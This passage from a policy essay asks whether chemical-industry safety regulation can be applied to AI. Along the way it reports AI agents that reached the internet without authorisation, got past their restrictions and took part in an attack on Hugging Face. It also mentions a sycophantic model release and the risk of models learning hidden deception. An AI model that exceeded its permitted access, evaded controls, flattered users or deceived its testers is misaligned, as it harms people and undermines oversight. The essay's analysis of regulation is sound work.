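4. So ordinary regulation can manage the dangers of AI.

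Here distance is part of the reason the conclusion is true of chemical plants, so its absence in AI is a critical difference in Bartha's sense. The difference matters more if more of the success came from keeping people away from the gas. Safety distances, consultation distances and evacuation all rely on distance. The other main measures are harder to classify.

| Measure | How it helps at a chemical plant | Does it rely on harm staying local? | What changes with AI |
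|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller stocks | Less gas can escape | Partly | A model's weights never run out |
| Safer processes | The poison is no longer there | No | Developers can leave out dangerous knowledge, if they can identify it |
| Inspection | Inspectors find broken equipment | No | Inspectors can check networks and monitoring more easily than weights |
| Incident reporting | Other plants can fix the same weakness | No | One report can help everyone who uses the same model |
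| Liability | Carelessness becomes expensive | Partly | Scattered victims may not know what harmed them |

Smaller stocks of a hazardous chemical limit how much gas can escape and how far away it is dangerous, but they have no close counterpart for AI. Deleting nine out of ten deployed copies of a model reduces how much work it can do at once, but anyone with a remaining copy can make more. The nearest equivalent is to limit the information each model contains and the systems it may access.

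Inspection carries over better. An inspector at Bhopal in December 1984 could have seen that the flare tower was missing a pipe, and one at Anthropic's testing contractor could have seen that the test network had an internet connection without any theory of how models think. But inspectors can't tell from a model's weights that it will flatter deluded people, and they may miss it in tests too.

Liability depends on how close victims are to the source of the harm. People who fall ill beside a factory have a good idea whom to sue, but the parents in The Gambia didn't, and neither would people in twenty countries who got bad advice from a flawed model. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, which compares transport with social media. When a vehicle crashes, investigators can usually trace the cause, and the manufacturer's reputation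 suffers at once. With social media, researchers still dispute what harm it has done, and regulators have acted slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

The ginger beer case favours holding AI developers liable. A customer who uses a model on a developer's servers cannot examine the weights, just as the woman could not examine the bottle. A firm that downloads an open-weight model can at least test it at length, so a court might treat the firm more like the workman with the crane.

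### How much of the safety comes from distance

Nobody seems to have measured how much each group of measures contributes, and EPA couldn't do it even for its own rules. Its accident figures give a hint, though, since 58 of the 59 people killed between 2004 and 2013 were on site. A buffer zone doesn't protect workers inside the plant, so for most of those who died, only preventing or containing the leak could have helped.

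The United States has no national safety distance, and roughly 177 million people live where a worst-case release could be dangerous. Yet chemical accidents killed only one of them in ten years. If distance were their main protection, one might expect more deaths, which suggests that prevention matters a great deal.

But the evidence is limited. Ten years is too short to judge protection against very rare disasters, and many people survived accidents by sheltering far enough away for the gas to have thinned. The count also excludes accidents with chemicals that the programme doesn't list, such as the ammonium nitrate that exploded at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, in 2013 and killed 15 people.

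Losing distance removes one layer of protection, but it doesn't defeat the argument from management. At a chemical plant, distance still protects people after everything else has failed, even against failures that nobody predicted. With AI, the remaining measures have to be more reliable to give the same protection.

A second critical difference is how much data there is for estimating risk. In *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a former ExxonMobil engineer explains that risk assessors in his old industry usually have years or decades of accident data and detailed models of what causes failures. AI developers have benchmarks instead. A Dutch planner can draw the line where the yearly risk of death is one in a million because somebody can estimate how often tanks leak, but nobody can estimate how often a new AI model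 will fail.

The engineer adds that mature industries don't start operations they can't show to be safe. The rules do roughly require this, although Bhopal is a counterexample in practice. He also admits in a footnote that companies will go to great lengths, including motivated reasoning, to avoid a shutdown. Under the rules, planners refuse permission for homes in the inner zone, and regulators can close a plant. Someone who wants to treat AI like the chemical industry should therefore accept that a regulator might refuse to let a developer train a model.

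### Who has a reason to regulate

Another conclusion depends heavily on harm staying local. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that countries will race to lower AI safety standards, because poor regulation leads to accidents "primarily locally", so a government that lets its companies be careless will see its own citizens suffer. They compare AI with nuclear power, where accidents turned the people affected against the industry in many countries, and no arms race followed.

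The history of chemical disasters supports this reasoning for harms that stay local. Italian voters lived near the plant at Meda, and Indian voters near the one at Bhopal. When the harm crossed borders, as it did on the Rhine, governments needed a treaty.

Like the pollution of the Rhine, the Medicare breach crossed a border, with an American company's mistake causing trouble for Australian officials. The breach doesn't flatly contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, who were writing about accidents from the adoption of AI and set aside cyberattacks and military uses. They also expected careful testing to come before risky use, and many of the known intrusions happened during tests. But those tests hurt outsiders, so a government that thinks only of its own citizens has less reason to regulate them than to regulate a gas tank.

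### What the chemical industry learned, and how slowly

Regulators learned many of the measures in the table from accidents. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers founded the Center for Chemical Process Safety in 1985 in response to Bhopal, so that companies could share what they knew about preventing major accidents. In 1992 the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, issued a rule for plants that handle large amounts of dangerous chemicals. It requires operators to analyse what could go wrong and to review changes before making them. Operators must also start investigating within 48 hours after any incident that caused, or could reasonably have caused, a catastrophic release.

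Reviewing changes is useful whether or not the harm stays near its source. A review might have led someone to question the decision to disconnect the refrigeration at Bhopal. A review of how changes combine could also have helped OpenAI before it released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

The learning was slow and incomplete, however. Union Carbide's plant at Institute, West Virginia, kept storing MIC for more than twenty years after Bhopal. In 2008, when Bayer owned the plant, an explosion killed two workers and threw debris around a tank of MIC, but the tank survived. Bayer then reduced its stock and gave up making MIC there in 2011.

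Bhopal also had warnings, but nobody with the power to fix the plant did so in time. A leak of phosgene, another poisonous gas, killed a worker at the plant in December 1981, and the local journalist Rajkumar Keswani began writing about the danger to the city the next year.

### Disasters that leave nobody to learn

The chemical industry could reform after Bhopal because engineers, lawmakers and most of the world's chemical plants were still there. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, argue that some risks don't allow reform afterwards. They distinguish harm that stays local from harm that spreads through connected systems and can't be undone, which they call ruin. For local harm, governments can weigh harms against benefits and learn from the record. Evidence of ruin comes too late to learn from,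 so they would require near-certainty that an activity is safe before anyone goes ahead with it.

People can often tell whether a risk is local or systemic by checking whether harm could spread through the system's connections, without estimating any probabilities. Taleb and colleagues class small-scale nuclear power as a local risk because its accidents affect a limited area. They class genetically modified crops as systemic because the crops can spread and crossbreed with wild plants.

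A toxic gas cloud would count as local. The paper doesn't discuss AI, but shared weights and open networks are the kind of connections it warns about. Harm can spread widely without being ruinous, though, as when CrowdStrike's fault went round the world and its customers still recovered. Systemic harm and irreversible harm often occur separately, but the paper's main table lists localised, recoverable harm on one side and systemic, irreversible harm on the other, as if the properties always went together.

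In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted disasters separately by scope (personal, local or global) and by whether the victims can recover. He called a disaster endurable if they can and terminal if it destroys or permanently cripples them. His example of a global but endurable harm was the thinning of the ozone layer. A disaster that is both global and terminal, such as human extinction, is an existential risk, and he pointed out that trial and error can't work against one.

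Bostrom's grid classifies disasters by scope and severity. On it, Bhopal was terminal for thousands of people but endurable for the city. AI's greater reach can make a local failure global, but it can't by itself make an endurable failure terminal. People can still learn from accidents unless they are both global and terminal. People who worry about losing control of AI think some failures would be both. The record of chemical accidents can't show whether they are right, since no chemical accident has come close to that.

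Taleb and colleagues argue that people should treat any real risk of ruin, however small, as if ruin were inevitable, and so rule it out. If an activity has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin each time, doing it 10,000 times brings the chance to about 63 per cent, and repeating it for ever makes ruin certain. But this calculation assumes that the risk never falls. If each repetition were half as risky as the one before, the total risk would never exceed 1 in 5,000. Whether ruin is inevitable therefore depends largely on whether people can learn from small failures quickly enough to bring the risk down.

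The rule is also hard to apply when every option carries some chance of ruin. Banning a technology, for example, might leave people without a defence against a pandemic. If ruin is infinitely bad, as the paper holds, any chance of it outweighs everything else, whether it comes from banning the technology or allowing it, and the rule gives no way to choose. Narayanan and Kapoor note that calculations with infinities tend to produce absurd results.

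### Resilience and its critics

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prepare to cope with failures than try to predict them. They call this resilience, which means acting before harm occurs so that people can limit it when it does. Their proposals include more technical expertise in government, early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and a duty to report harmful incidents. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading seems to have played a part, regulators introduced new mechanisms to halt trading. Narayanan and Kapoor take that as a model for new uses of AI.

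They also want many organisations to have powerful AI, including through open-weight models. They argue that if only a few companies are allowed to develop it, a single weakness could affect everything built on those companies' products, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

The AI Futures Project doubts that wider availability makes a crisis easier to handle. It asks whether a government could more easily cut off money to terrorists in a world with a few large banks or in one with thousands of cryptocurrencies. This is a good example, but it concerns control over users, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor's example concerns a shared fault. A country could have a dozen competing suppliers that each host their own model and can withdraw it. That would limit shared faults without giving up control. Publishing weights adds more variety but makes recalls impossible.

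The two sides disagree more deeply about how many chances there will be to learn from mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI systems to prove themselves in minor jobs before anyone gives them important ones, so that dangerous behaviour shows up early. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research could show it to be zero. The reply compares this to early 2020, when some commentators thought a pandemic too speculative to worry about. It concedes that other scares came to nothing, such as the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet, but says that uncertainty is no reason to act as if a danger didn't exist. It says that having many chances would be better, but argues for being ready for a world with "exactly one chance".

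The events of July 2026 are some evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. The news led Anthropic to find three incidents of its own by 24 July, which it published on 30 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company tightened the controls on its computing clusters and changed its alarms so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day of the week. These failures crossed borders and company boundaries, but they did little damage, and people learned from them within days. The chemical industry took years to make many of its changes after Bhopal.

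Lowenstein Sandler cautions that two disclosures in nine days don't establish a pattern across the industry. The learning also didn't prevent the next failure, when another OpenAI agent got past its restrictions on 20 September. The MIRI essay distinguishes evident failures, like a flat tyre, from hidden ones, like a flat spare that the driver discovers only when he needs it. If developers train a model to pass tests for deception, they may teach it to deceive without getting caught. That would turn an evident failure into a hidden one, and people can't learn much from small failures they don't see.

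Both camps want compulsory incident reporting, and the AI Futures Project describes Narayanan and Kapoor as "maybe 75% allies". It also passes Bartha's test, because one company's report is useful to another however far apart they are. OSHA's rule covers incidents that could have caused a catastrophe as well as those that did. If a similar rule had required OpenAI to investigate its agents' unauthorised internet use in late May and tell other developers, Anthropic might have started its search about eight weeks earlier, and OpenAI might have closed the gap before its agents reached Hugging Face.
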